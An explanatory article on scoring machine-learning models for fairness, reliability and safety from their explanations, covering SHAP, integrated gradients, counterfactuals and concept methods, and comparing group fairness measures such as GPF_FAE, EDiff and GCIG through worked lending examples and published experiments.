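# Scoring a model's fairness, reliability and safety from its explanations

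## What does it mean to score a model by its explanations?

A machine-learning model is a program that has learned from examples how to turn an input, such as a loan application or a chest X-ray, into an output, such as a decision or a diagnosis. Developers usually grade a model on its outputs. Accuracy is the share of cases it gets right. Outcome fairness is equality between groups in decisions or errors, whatever the reasons. A common measure of it is the demographic parity difference, the gap between two groups' rates of positive decisions. Interpretability methods add another kind of evidence by producing explanations, which are descriptions of what a model's result depended on. An explanation-derived score is a number about the model computed from these explanations, such as how heavily a lender's model relies on sex, or how much of an image classifier's evidence lies on the object rather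 than the background.

### Right answers for bad reasons

The case for scoring a model by its explanations starts from a weakness of accuracy, which is that a model can get the right answers for the wrong reasons. Machine-learning researchers call such models Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. *Model Science* (2025) recounts the best-known case, an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag that often appeared in horse photographs. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on marks specific to each hospital, which correlated with how common pneumonia was there. Such a model can look excellent on X-rays from the same hospitals, but the marks are no help in detecting pneumonia at a new one.

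Large current models, or at least the tests used on them, have the same problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, tested 13 configurations of openly available models on six sets of medical multiple-choice questions with images. Average accuracy was 62.63% with everything provided, 53.96% without the image, and 29.71% with only the answer options. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that four leading models of late 2025 kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy on six image benchmarks without the images. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, and it beat human radiologists and every leading model they compared it with. A high score on these tests is therefore poor evidence that a model can read a scan, although, as Wang and colleagues point out, the results don't prove that models ignore images they do have. Reading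 the model's written reasoning doesn't solve this problem, since Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between the image descriptions that models wrote with a picture and those they wrote without one.

Outcome statistics leave a similar gap because they don't show the reasons for a model's decisions. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes two hypothetical loan applicants who match in everything except a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race that should not affect decisions. The model approves both, but it penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. The outcomes are equal, but the model fails procedural fairness because it uses different reasons to judge similar people from different groups.

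### Kinds of explanation

The commonest explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a signed share of the model's output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the method known as SHAP. It starts from a base value, the output one would expect knowing nothing about the case. Now reveal the features one at a time. Each time a feature becomes known the expected output moves, and the feature gets the credit for the move. How far it moves depends on what came before, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The rule comes from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work in game theory on dividing a joint payoff among players. For feature i out of d features,

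φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output to expect when one knows only the features in S. The last bracket is the move that feature i causes when it arrives just after S. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S come before i. The attributions add up to the output minus the base value. Twenty features already make about a million sets, so practical versions work from a sample or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model.

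Calculating v(S) involves a choice, because most models cannot run with features missing and something has to fill the gaps. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two common ways to fill them. The interventional version uses values from reference cases, whether or not those values are plausible alongside the known ones. The conditional version uses only values that tend to occur alongside the known ones. The two agree in general only if the features are statistically independent, which is rare in data about people.

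Integrated gradients is the main alternative for neural networks. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an input changes, and the obvious idea of reading importance straight off the gradient fails in simple cases. Take an output that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x accounts for the whole output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore add up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

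IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ( ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ) dα

Here F is the model and α moves the input from the baseline (α = 0) to x (α = 1). These attributions also sum to the output at x minus the output at the baseline.

A baseline is the reference input, or set of inputs, against which a method measures an attribution. For photographs it is often a black image. Changing the baseline can change the attributions even when the model and its output stay the same. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two features, with both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. The attributions differ because each set explains why the output is 1 rather than its value at that baseline. Methods can also disagree when they use the same baseline. For a model that outputs the smaller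 of two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley's rule splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who worked through this case, thought it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer.

An interaction is the joint effect of a set of input parts on the output, beyond the effects of its smaller subsets. For two features it equals v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅). In the multiplying model, with the baseline (0, 0), this comes to 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the whole output is interaction. Ordinary attributions have to divide this amount among single features, which can mislead. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a credit example. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score,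 though neither adds anything alone. Past late payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley's rule gives 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a letter giving the top two reasons would list late payment and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting late payment or inquiries would.

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, so it doesn't need to divide credit among the inputs. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them at £45,000. Ideally the change is the smallest that works, but finding it requires a way to compare a change in income with, say, a change of job, and Wachter and colleagues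 leave the choice of measure open. The recourse cost is how much a rejected person would have to change to be accepted. The counterfactual describes only the model, not whether the person could raise their income or what else would change if they did.

All of these methods work on inputs, which suits a loan form with a dozen named fields better than an image, where a single pixel means little by itself. Other methods examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A learned feature is a pattern the network has learned to detect, found in a single neuron or in a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the activations.

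Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, built a concept-based explanation from a linear classifier. To test whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, they run pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network, then train the classifier to separate the two sets of activations at one layer. The direction perpendicular to the dividing boundary represents "striped". They then nudge the activations of each zebra picture in that direction. The concept's score is the share of zebra pictures for which this raises the network's zebra score. The nudge is needed because the classifier alone shows only that information is present in the activations, and a network can carry information that its output never uses. Any random set of pictures will also produce a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically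 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

Unlike probes and concept directions, a sparse autoencoder does not need anyone to name the property in advance. It is a second network, trained to reconstruct the original activations accurately using only a few features at a time from a large dictionary. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "legal language" or "insults". The label is their interpretation and can be wrong even when the reconstruction is accurate.

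### Grading the model and grading the explanation

In much of the literature on "evaluating explanations", the scores measure the quality of the explanation and don't directly measure the model. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, sorted almost all the formulas they found into four families. Robustness is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, complexity is how much effort it takes to follow, homogeneity is whether explanations are equally good for different subgroups, and faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does.

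Explanation-derived scores are meant for comparing models, not for evaluating explanation methods, as Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023) state in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*. One of their scores measures the average overlap between the most important features in the whole dataset and the most important features in each subgroup.

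Scoring a model is hard to separate in practice from scoring its explanations, because the model's score is computed from them. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) distinguish errors in how the model describes the world from errors in how the explanation describes the model. A score meant to detect faults in the model also picks up faults in the explanation. If an attribution method wrongly reports that sex had no influence, the fairness score computed from it will be perfect. If explanations are less accurate for a minority group, that inaccuracy may look like unequal treatment when groups are compared. Robustness scores are similarly ambiguous, since an explanation may be unstable because the method is poor or because the model itself changes sharply at that point. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that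 separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method.

Checking that an explanation is faithful before computing a score from it helps, but faithfulness has no single measure. Shanklin and colleagues compared three published criteria and proved that any two of them can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose, for example, that a model adds 0.6 to its output if a patient's notes mention fever or chills, and 0.4 if they mention a cough. The notes mention all three, so the output is 1. One explanation names fever and another names cough. The "sufficiency" criterion keeps only the named word, and it favors fever, which gives an output of 0.6 against 0.4 for cough. The "comprehensiveness" criterion deletes only the named word, and it favors cough, because deleting cough lowers the output to 0.6 while deleting fever leaves it at 1, since the notes still mention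 chills. Both criteria are reasonable readings of "accurate", and which one fits depends on what people will use the explanation for.

### A recipe in four steps

Explanation-derived scores look very different on the page, with their own symbols and acronyms, but most follow one procedure.

1. Extract explanations of the model's outputs for a set of cases.
2. Choose a standard for what the model ought to depend on.
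3. Measure how far each explanation lies from that standard.
4. Aggregate the distances into one number.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 are technical. Step 2 sets the standard that justifies words like "fair" or "safe", and interpretability research cannot supply that standard. Another score from Munoz and colleagues lacks one. It measures how far a model's feature importances are from being evenly spread, on the reasoning that a model with a few dominant features is easier to explain. This is a reasonable measure of simplicity but not of fairness, since a lending model that decided on sex alone would get the highest possible score.

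The standard for judging a model's explanations has to come from the domain. Sex is a legitimate and sometimes necessary clue in diagnosis but a forbidden one in lending, so attributing a prediction to sex counts for a diagnostic model and against a lending model. Medicine has no fixed list of good and bad features either. Wang and colleagues judge relevance question by question, because a chest tube visible in an X-ray may be the finding a question asks about, or may give away the diagnosis without any evidence from the lungs. In criminal law, guilt and punishment are based on what a person did, so a defendant's neighbourhood is a bad reason for a longer sentence even if it helps to predict reoffending. For a language model's safety, somebody must decide which internal features count as dangerous and in what circumstances.

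Equality law also changes over time. Shanklin and colleagues record that a 2026 rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, the main US regulation against discrimination in credit. Under that test, a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects. The rule kept the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, and the duty to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for refusal. Even if a lender's model stayed the same, the right standard for judging it under that regulation changed with the rule. Fairness, reliability and safety are in this sense domain-specific goals, and a score named after one of them is incomplete unless it specifies whose standard it uses.

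### A worked example

Suppose a lender computes a score of 0.8 × income + 0.4 × group and approves anyone above 0.5. The lender standardises income to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Group is a protected attribute that is either 0 or 1, and half the applicants are in each group, so its mean is 0.5. Applicants A and B both have an income of +1. A is in group 1 and scores 1.2, and B is in group 0 and scores 0.8, so the lender approves both.

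For a linear formula with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP value reduces to weight × (value − mean). Income therefore gets 0.8 × (1 − 0) = 0.8 for both applicants. Group gets 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.2 for A and 0.4 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.2 for B. Adding the base value of 0.2 to each applicant's attributions gives that applicant's score. Both applicants get the same decision, but their attributions for group differ by 0.4.

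Equality law supplies the standard that group should make no difference between people who are otherwise alike. The distance for this pair is 0.4. Every pair with equal incomes gives the same figure, so the average is also 0.4. Other choices at step 3 would give other numbers. For example, group's share of the attribution, ignoring signs, is 20% (0.2 out of 1.0) for both applicants but only 11% for people with an income of +2, so a score based on shares depends on the incomes in the sample.

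The 0.4 can affect who is approved, since any approval line between 0.8 and 1.2 would have approved only one of the pair. It also affects recourse. If two people with an income of −1 are rejected, the one in group 1 needs 1.125 more units of income to be approved and the one in group 0 needs 1.625, which is half a standard deviation more. The demographic parity difference could be zero despite this. If group 0 earned half a standard deviation more on average, with the same spread, the two groups would have equal approval rates even though the lender still added 0.4 for membership of group 1.

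The 0.4 depends on choices made at step 1, which is a problem for the explanation-derived score. Suppose an analyst compares each applicant only with members of the applicant's own group. Everyone in that baseline has the same group value, so the attribution to group is zero and the gap vanishes, although the model has not changed. An explanation can also give group credit when the model ignores it. Suppose a second model is 0.8 × income, and average income is +0.5 in group 1 and −0.5 in group 0. Conditional SHAP still gives group some credit, because knowing someone's group changes the income one would expect. For A, learning the group first moves the expected score from 0 to 0.4, and learning it after income does not change the score, so the average is +0.2.

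| Model | How the analyst computes SHAP | A (income, group) | B (income, group) | Gap on group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses group | One baseline for everyone | (0.8, +0.2) | (0.8, −0.2) | 0.4 |
| Uses group | Baseline from the applicant's own group | (0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 0 |
| Ignores group | Interventional version | (0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 0 |
| Ignores group | Conditional version | (0.6, +0.2) | (1.0, −0.2) | 0.4 |

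The arithmetic in the table is correct, but a model that uses group and a model that does not can both score 0.4, and both can score 0. An analyst may even want the conditional version when worried about a proxy, which is a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute. The score then measures something other than whether the model uses group, so it needs a different name.

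### Validity

A score is valid if it measures the property it is named after. The idea comes from educational and psychological testing, where people worried that an exam might reward good guessing. A score can be valid for one use and not another. For example, the 0.4 in the last row of the table could be a valid measure of association with group but not of direct discrimination.

Some of the evidence for validity is argument. Shanklin and colleagues, borrowing from measurement theory in social science, distinguish disagreements about what a concept means, about how to make it precise for a given use, and between instruments meant to measure the same precisely defined quantity. Experiments can settle disputes between instruments, for instance by checking whether the instruments converge, but not whether a lender's standard ought to cover proxies. Anyone proposing a score should give a legal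 or ethical reason for that choice.

The rest has to come from tests. Researchers can build a model whose dependencies they know, as with the two lending formulas, and check that the score recovers them. They can also intervene on the suspected cue. Wang and colleagues took 306 questions in which the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, and edited the options to remove that clue while keeping the medical content and the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points. Models chose the edited wrong options 9.47 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.87 points less often. We would expect this pattern if length had been influencing the models, and not if the questions had simply become harder. If an explanation-derived score indicates dependence on option length, it should fall after training that removes the dependence and stay the same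 when an analyst reruns the explanation method with a new random seed.

The most demanding test of a score is whether it predicts how models behave. If a reliability score for pneumonia detectors measures reliability, the models that score low because they rely on hospital marks should be the ones that fail on images from a hospital that was not in their training data.

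## Can comparing explanations across groups show that a model is unfair?

In the worked example, the explanations for two applicants with equal incomes differed only in the attribution to group. Several teams have turned this kind of comparison into a fairness score for a whole model. They reason that if a model is procedurally fair, similar people from different groups should get similar explanations.

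*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) proposed an early test for demographic parity, which averages the absolute SHAP value of the protected attribute over everyone. An average well above zero would indicate a violation. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) proved that this one attribution is enough when the model is linear and its features are statistically independent. They also found a simple case where it fails. One feature takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the protected attribute is the square of that feature, so it is either 1 or 4. The model outputs the feature and ignores the attribute. Both interventional and conditional SHAP give the attribute exactly zero for everyone. Yet the outputs are −1 or 1 in the first group and −2 or 2 in the second, so a cut-off of 1.5 would accept half of the second group and nobody from the first.

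Later measures therefore compare whole explanations, including the attributions to features that might be proxies.

### Who should get the same explanation?

Comparing whole explanations means deciding which people ought to have the same one. In the survey that described the two hypothetical loan applicants, Popoola and Sheppard give a general definition, which they call conditional invariance:

P(E(X) ∈ · | X_rel = x_rel, A = a) = P(E(X) ∈ · | X_rel = x_rel, A = b)

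E(X) is the explanation, A is the protected attribute, and a and b are any two of its values. X_rel stands for the task-relevant features, which exclude the protected attribute and its proxies. The dot stands for any set of possible explanations. The equation has to hold for every value of x_rel, so among people who share the same relevant features, each group should have the same mix of explanations.

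The definition refers to a mix because people who share the relevant features can still differ in other ways. Suppose income and debt are relevant and postcode is not. Applicants with the same income and debt may live in different places, and their explanations will differ if the model penalises certain postcodes. If those postcodes are more common in one group, the mixes differ and the model fails. If postcode is added to the relevant features, the definition compares only people who live in the same place and get the same penalty, so the same model passes. The result therefore depends on which features are counted as relevant.

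Mougan and colleagues avoid choosing a list by comparing whole groups. They define equal treatment to mean that a person's explanation carries no information about that person's group. To test this, they train a second classifier to predict the group from the SHAP values. They measure its success by the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, which is 0.5 if the explanations are uninformative. Equal treatment is stricter than demographic parity. SHAP values add up to the model's output minus a constant, so groups with the same distribution of explanations must also have the same distribution of outputs, and a model with unequal outcomes always fails the test.

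A model can give two groups equal outcomes and still fail a comparison of their explanations. In one of Mougan and colleagues' examples, the output is the sum of two features. In one group, the first feature is usually around 2 and the second around −2, and in the other group these values are swapped. The sums have the same distribution in both groups, but the explanations don't. This model doesn't seem unfair, since it applies one formula with equal weights to everybody. It fails because the groups have different feature values. *MESD* (2026) objects to comparing explanations directly because people with different features should have different explanations. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) nevertheless keeps the whole-group definition, which has the advantage of catching proxies that nobody thought to list.

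Another approach avoids comparing different people at all. Explanation Difference, or EDiff, is a measure by Germino and colleagues that Popoola and Sheppard describe in their survey. It switches each person's protected attribute, leaves everything else alone, and records how far the explanation moves:

EDiff = Σⱼ average of | φⱼ(x with A = 0) − φⱼ(x with A = 1) |

where φⱼ is the attribution to feature j and the average runs over people. The lender who added 0.4 for membership of group 1 gets an EDiff of 0.4. But switching someone's recorded sex doesn't change their job title or shopping history. A model that never receives the attribute gets a perfect zero, however much it relies on proxies.

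### GPF_FAE, a score from matched pairs

In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) look for real people who resemble each other. Their score, GPF_FAE (group procedural fairness based on feature attribution explanations), takes four steps to compute.

1. Draw 50 people at random from one group in the test data, and find the most similar member of the other group for each. Repeat in the opposite direction, which makes 100 pairs. Similarity is ordinary straight-line distance, after rescaling every feature to the same mean and spread.
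2. Compute the SHAP values of all 200 people. Each person now has a vector, a list with one number per feature.
3. Measure how far apart the two groups' sets of vectors are, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy.
4. Run a permutation test to see whether chance could explain the difference. The resulting p-value is the score, and a score of 0.05 or less counts as unfair.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) depends on a kernel k, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. In its usual form,

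MMD² = average k within group 1 + average k within group 0 − 2 × average k between the groups

If the groups have the same distribution of explanations, vectors are as similar between groups as within them, and the terms cancel. For example, suppose the kernel is exp(−distance) and every applicant has an income of +1. The lender who uses group gives everyone in group 1 the vector (0.8, +0.2) and everyone in group 0 the vector (0.8, −0.2). Similarity is 1 within each group and exp(−0.4), or about 0.67, between them, so MMD² is about 0.66. For a lender who ignores group, MMD² is 0. MMD also detects differences in spread and shape that a comparison of averages would miss.

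Two finite samples almost never have an MMD of exactly zero, so Wang and colleagues need to know how large an MMD chance alone would produce. The permutation test pools the 200 vectors, splits them at random into two sets of 100, and computes the MMD again. It repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of random splits whose MMD is at least as large as the real one. A small p-value means that random splits rarely differ as much as the actual groups do.

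A score near 1 requires close matches as well as similar treatment. If the two sets were unrelated samples from the same distribution, the p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and would average 0.5. It gets close to 1 because of the matching. When everyone has a near-twin in the other group, the two groups resemble each other more than random splits do, since random splits often put both twins on the same side.

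### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested the score on one synthetic dataset and eight real ones, which cover subjects such as income, credit, law school and reoffending. They ran each experiment ten times. They trained small neural networks to be fair by using only features weakly correlated with the protected attribute, and on eight of the nine datasets these networks scored between 0.943 and 1.000. The networks they built to be unfair scored between 0.000 and 0.012.

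The exception was a fair network on the German credit data, which scored 0.525, close to what unmatched samples would average. The matching had therefore achieved very little, because the test set held only 200 of the dataset's 1,000 people, too few to find 100 close pairs. When Wang and colleagues searched all 1,000 people for partners, the average distance within a pair fell from 2.772 to 2.331 and the score rose to 0.708. On a much larger Dutch dataset, a fair model's score climbed as they enlarged the pool of possible partners, and levelled off at about 1,200 people. They recommend a pool of at least 1,000.

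Wang and colleagues also tried artificial partners. For each person in the German data, they used a statistical model of the other group to generate between 100 and 2,000 artificial people, then kept the closest match. This gave more accurate scores than the scarce real matches, but they still prefer real partners where there are enough, because artificial ones introduce their own assumptions and artefacts.

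The unfair networks provide weaker evidence than their scores suggest, because Wang and colleagues selected them by their SHAP values. A network qualified if its attributions to the protected attribute pushed the two groups in opposite directions. Ordinary training did not produce such a network on the law school data or on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending among US defendants, so the researchers slightly rewarded the network for unequal outcomes until it qualified. Given this selection, it is unsurprising that a score made from SHAP values separated the groups. This check shows that the matching and the permutation test work, but not that the SHAP values were right.

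The logistic regression test isn't circular in this way. A logistic regression converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, so the weight on a feature shows directly how much the model relies on it. Wang and colleagues set the weight on the protected attribute by hand, raising it from zero in 50 steps. The score fell as the weight rose on all nine datasets. This is the best evidence for GPF_FAE, since how unfair each model is can be read from its formula. But it covers only direct use of the protected attribute in a simple model. The highest weight also varied between datasets, from 0.2 to 5, so the test shows that the score can rank versions of a model on the same data, but not that a score of 0.3 means the same thing for lending as for law school.

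In another check on these regressions, Wang and colleagues replaced SHAP with integrated gradients and with a simpler method that multiplies each feature by its gradient. The three sets of scores had correlations close to 1. SHAP took 85 seconds on average, while each of the gradient methods took about a quarter of a second. The agreement was almost guaranteed, because the features had a mean of zero, and for a weighted sum of such features all three methods reduce to weight × value, given a baseline of zero. Converting the sum into a probability changes this only somewhat. The methods can disagree when features interact, as they often do in neural networks, but a regression of this kind has no interactions in its weighted sum.

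### A p-value is not an amount of unfairness

GPF_FAE is a p-value, so it depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference between groups. This makes it a poor scale from unfair to fair, though the logistic regression results might suggest using it as one. Suppose the average attribution to one feature differs between two groups by a fifth of a standard deviation. An ordinary test comparing the averages would give a p-value of about 0.65 with 10 people in each group, 0.16 with 100, and 0.002 with 500. The model would be judged unfair only in the last case, even though the model and the difference are the same in all three.

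Wang and colleagues saw this dependence when they varied the number of pairs from 10 to 500. Scores for the fair models stayed roughly stable, but the score detected the unfair models properly only as the number of pairs increased. They chose 100 pairs to balance reliability against computing time. A model that passes with 100 pairs may still treat the groups differently enough for 500 pairs to reveal it. With a very large sample, a model could fail over a difference too small to affect anyone's decision. Reporting the MMD as well, with a margin of error, would be more informative.

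### COMPAS and the problem of matching

A network trained in the ordinary way on the COMPAS data passed with a score of 0.619, far above the threshold for unfairness, yet its demographic parity difference was 0.239. This means the share of people it predicted would reoffend differed by 23.9 percentage points between African-American defendants and everyone else. The gap in the data was 13.2 points, so the network widened it. A network trained the same way on the law school data also passed, with a score of 0.422 and a demographic parity difference of 0.201. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's decision process can be relatively unbiased even when its outcomes are very unequal.

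That may be correct. If a model relies on criminal records and one group has longer records, its predictions will differ between groups, but two matched defendants will have similar records and therefore similar explanations. The same would happen if the records were longer partly because police patrolled some neighbourhoods more heavily. Matching holds the record fixed, so the score can't detect unfairness that comes through the record. The whole-group test of Mougan and colleagues would fail this network for its unequal outcomes alone. The results differ because matching treats recorded differences between defendants as legitimate grounds for different predictions, and the whole-group test doesn't.

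Wang and colleagues' definition allows the measure of similarity to depend on the task, but their experiments use straight-line distance over the features, proxies included. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard warn that this kind of matching may itself be confounded. How much the matching hides depends on how closely a proxy follows the protected attribute. To find which features were responsible for a low score, Wang and colleagues repeated the test one feature at a time. On the synthetic data, the test picked out the protected attribute and a feature that nearly duplicated it in every run. On the Adult income dataset, it always picked out sex and "relationship", which has the value "husband" or "wife" for about 11,000 people. A husband's closest match among the women is unlikely to be recorded as a husband, so the two still differ on that feature, and the difference shows up in their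 explanations. But if the proxy is postcode, and 70% of one group and 30% of the other live in a penalised area, many people can be matched within that area. Both members of each of those pairs get the penalty, so the score can miss a moderate proxy like this one.

*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) reports Xiang and Raji's argument that machine-learning researchers use the word "procedural" too narrowly. In law, procedural justice concerns the rules that guide a decision-maker and the process of reaching a just outcome, so Xiang and Raji would examine the whole system around an algorithm and how people use it. For example, a court could use a model with a perfect GPF_FAE score and still give defendants no chance to correct an error in their records.

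### Comparing how good the explanations are

In *Fairness and Explainability*, Zhao, Wang and Derr (2023) compare the quality of the explanations that different groups get, and regard a model as biased if one group consistently gets better explanations than another. They considered comparing the explanations themselves but decided against it. They call the link between differences in explanations and bias controversial, because explanations naturally vary and it takes expert knowledge to say which variations matter.

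Their measure of quality is a form of faithfulness. They remove the feature that the explanation ranks as most important and check whether a correct prediction becomes wrong. If it does, the explanation had found something that mattered. They then select the top K percent of explanations by quality and compute two gaps:

ΔREF = | share of group 0 in the top K percent − share of group 1 in the top K percent |

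ΔVEF = | average quality of group 0's top explanations − average quality of group 1's top explanations |

The first is called the ratio-based gap and the second is called the value-based gap. Zhao and colleagues use both because two groups can have equal shares in the top K percent even when one group's explanations in that top K percent are always better.

A model can have smaller quality gaps than another but less equal outcomes. On the German credit data, an ordinary network had the largest demographic parity difference of the four methods that Zhao and colleagues compared, at 39.8 percentage points, but the smallest quality gaps, at 4.5 points for ΔREF and 8.9 for ΔVEF. Their own method, which trains a network to reduce both quality gaps, cut the outcome difference to 7.2 points but had quality gaps of 10.0 and 12.9. The ΔVEF figures varied by about 9 points between runs, so their order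 could be due to chance. Even so, these results are no evidence that small quality gaps go with equal outcomes.

Explanations can differ in measured quality between groups even when they are equally accurate. Consider a model that adds up three contributions and approves anyone above 0.5. One applicant has contributions of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, totaling 0.6. Removing the largest leaves 0.3 and changes the decision. Another has 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, totaling 1.2. Removing the largest leaves 0.7, so the decision stays the same. If both approvals were correct, the first explanation counts as high quality and the second as low quality, although both describe the model perfectly. A group with more borderline cases would therefore appear to get better explanations.

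Measuring the accuracy of explanations more directly still reveals gaps between groups. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) checked how often simple explanatory models reached the same decisions as the models they imitated. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets, which covered income, law school, intensive care and reoffending. One of the explanation methods was LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour around a single case. For the neural network trained on the law school data, LIME's accuracy for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below its average. For the network that predicted income, LIME's accuracy differed by 20.6 points between the sexes.

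SHAP had no gap between groups when it used every feature, because its attributions add up exactly to the model's output. Gaps appeared when the explanations used fewer features, as explanations for human readers usually do. Even a complete set of SHAP values can divide the total wrongly between features, which this check wouldn't detect. The worst-explained group wasn't always the minority, so an auditor can't assume which group gets the poorer explanations.

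Inaccurate explanations can mislead an auditor about a model's outcomes. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the demographic parity gap in the explanatory model, minus the gap in the original, equals the difference between the groups' average errors. Suppose a model approves 60% of each group. The explanatory model copies it perfectly for one group but wrongly refuses some people in the other, so it approves only 50% of them. An auditor reading the explanations would see a 10-point gap that doesn't exist. Errors in the other direction could hide a real gap.

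The theorem concerns average errors, so wrong approvals and wrong refusals can cancel out, as they did with the income network. LIME's accuracy differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but its average error differed by only 0.8 points. An auditor would have estimated the overall gap almost correctly from explanations that were wrong much more often for one sex, but those explanations would have been less reliable for the individuals who received them.

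Balagopalan and colleagues simulated how such gaps might affect law school admissions. The simulated admissions officer's decisions became less accurate for the group with worse explanations. They estimated that, with more than 60,000 applicants a year, over 200 applications could be decided wrongly for this reason. Their figures for how explanations influence people came from studies of a different task, so the estimate only illustrates a possible harm.

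*MESD* compares another aspect of quality, the stability of explanations when the input changes slightly. It compares combinations of attributes because explanations might be unstable for Black women even if there is little difference between the sexes or between races overall. Results of this kind can depend heavily on the explanation method. Popoola and Sheppard's survey describes a related measure, tested on reoffending data. With SHAP alone, the difference in stability between the groups was not significant (p = 0.96), but with an average of SHAP and LIME it was highly significant (p = 0.002).

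Noisier explanations for one group can also lower a GPF_FAE score, because the extra spread in that group's attributions adds to the difference that MMD measures between the groups.

### Comparing baselines

The newest measure keeps the person fixed and changes what the explanation compares them with. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, call it Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients, or GCIG. For each group g and each true outcome y, they average the features of everyone in that group with that outcome. This average person, b_{y,g}, serves as a baseline. They explain each prediction twice with integrated gradients, once against each group's baseline, and rescale both explanations to a length of 1. The disparity for one person is proportional to the distance between the two:

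V(x; y) = ‖ IG(x; b_{y,0}) / ‖IG(x; b_{y,0})‖ − IG(x; b_{y,1}) / ‖IG(x; b_{y,1})‖ ‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The score averages V over people with the same true outcome, then combines the averages for each outcome. A lower score is better. Popoola and Sheppard read a high score as a sign that the model's reasoning depends on a person's group.

In a linear model, integrated gradients give each feature weight × (value − baseline). Subtracting one explanation from the other before rescaling cancels the person's own value and leaves weight × (difference between the group averages). The score therefore responds to any reliance on a feature whose average differs between groups, whether or not the model uses group membership.

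Three hypothetical lenders illustrate how this measure compares with the others. The first uses group membership directly, and the groups' average incomes are equal. The second uses only income, and the groups' average incomes are one unit apart. The third penalises a postcode where 70% of one group and 30% of the other live, and average incomes are again equal. In all three examples, these averages hold among people with the same true outcome, and exact matches are available.

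| Lender's formula | Matched pairs (GPF_FAE) | Whole groups (equal treatment) | Attribute switched (EDiff) | Group baselines (GCIG before rescaling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × income + 0.4 × group | Differ | Differ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 × income | Same | Differ | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 × income − 0.4 × postcode | Same | Differ | 0 | 0.16 |

GCIG gives the lender who ignores group a worse result than the lender who discriminates openly. Rescaling doesn't fix this. For the income-only lender, an applicant whose income lies between the two group averages then gets the maximum distance of 2, because income counts in their favor with one baseline and against them with the other. Everyone else gets 0. None of the four measures distinguishes income, which is an acceptable reason for refusing a loan, from postcode, which perhaps isn't. Matching and switching let both pass, and the other two flag both.

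In Popoola and Sheppard's experiments on four datasets, networks with no fairness training had GCIG scores between 0.169 and 0.193. Five established methods for making outcomes fairer gave scores between 0.116 and 0.255. A network trained to reduce both GCIG and unequal errors scored between 0.034 and 0.066, with little or no loss of predictive performance. This result shows that training can lower the score, but it is weak evidence of fairer reasoning because the network was trained to reduce that same score.

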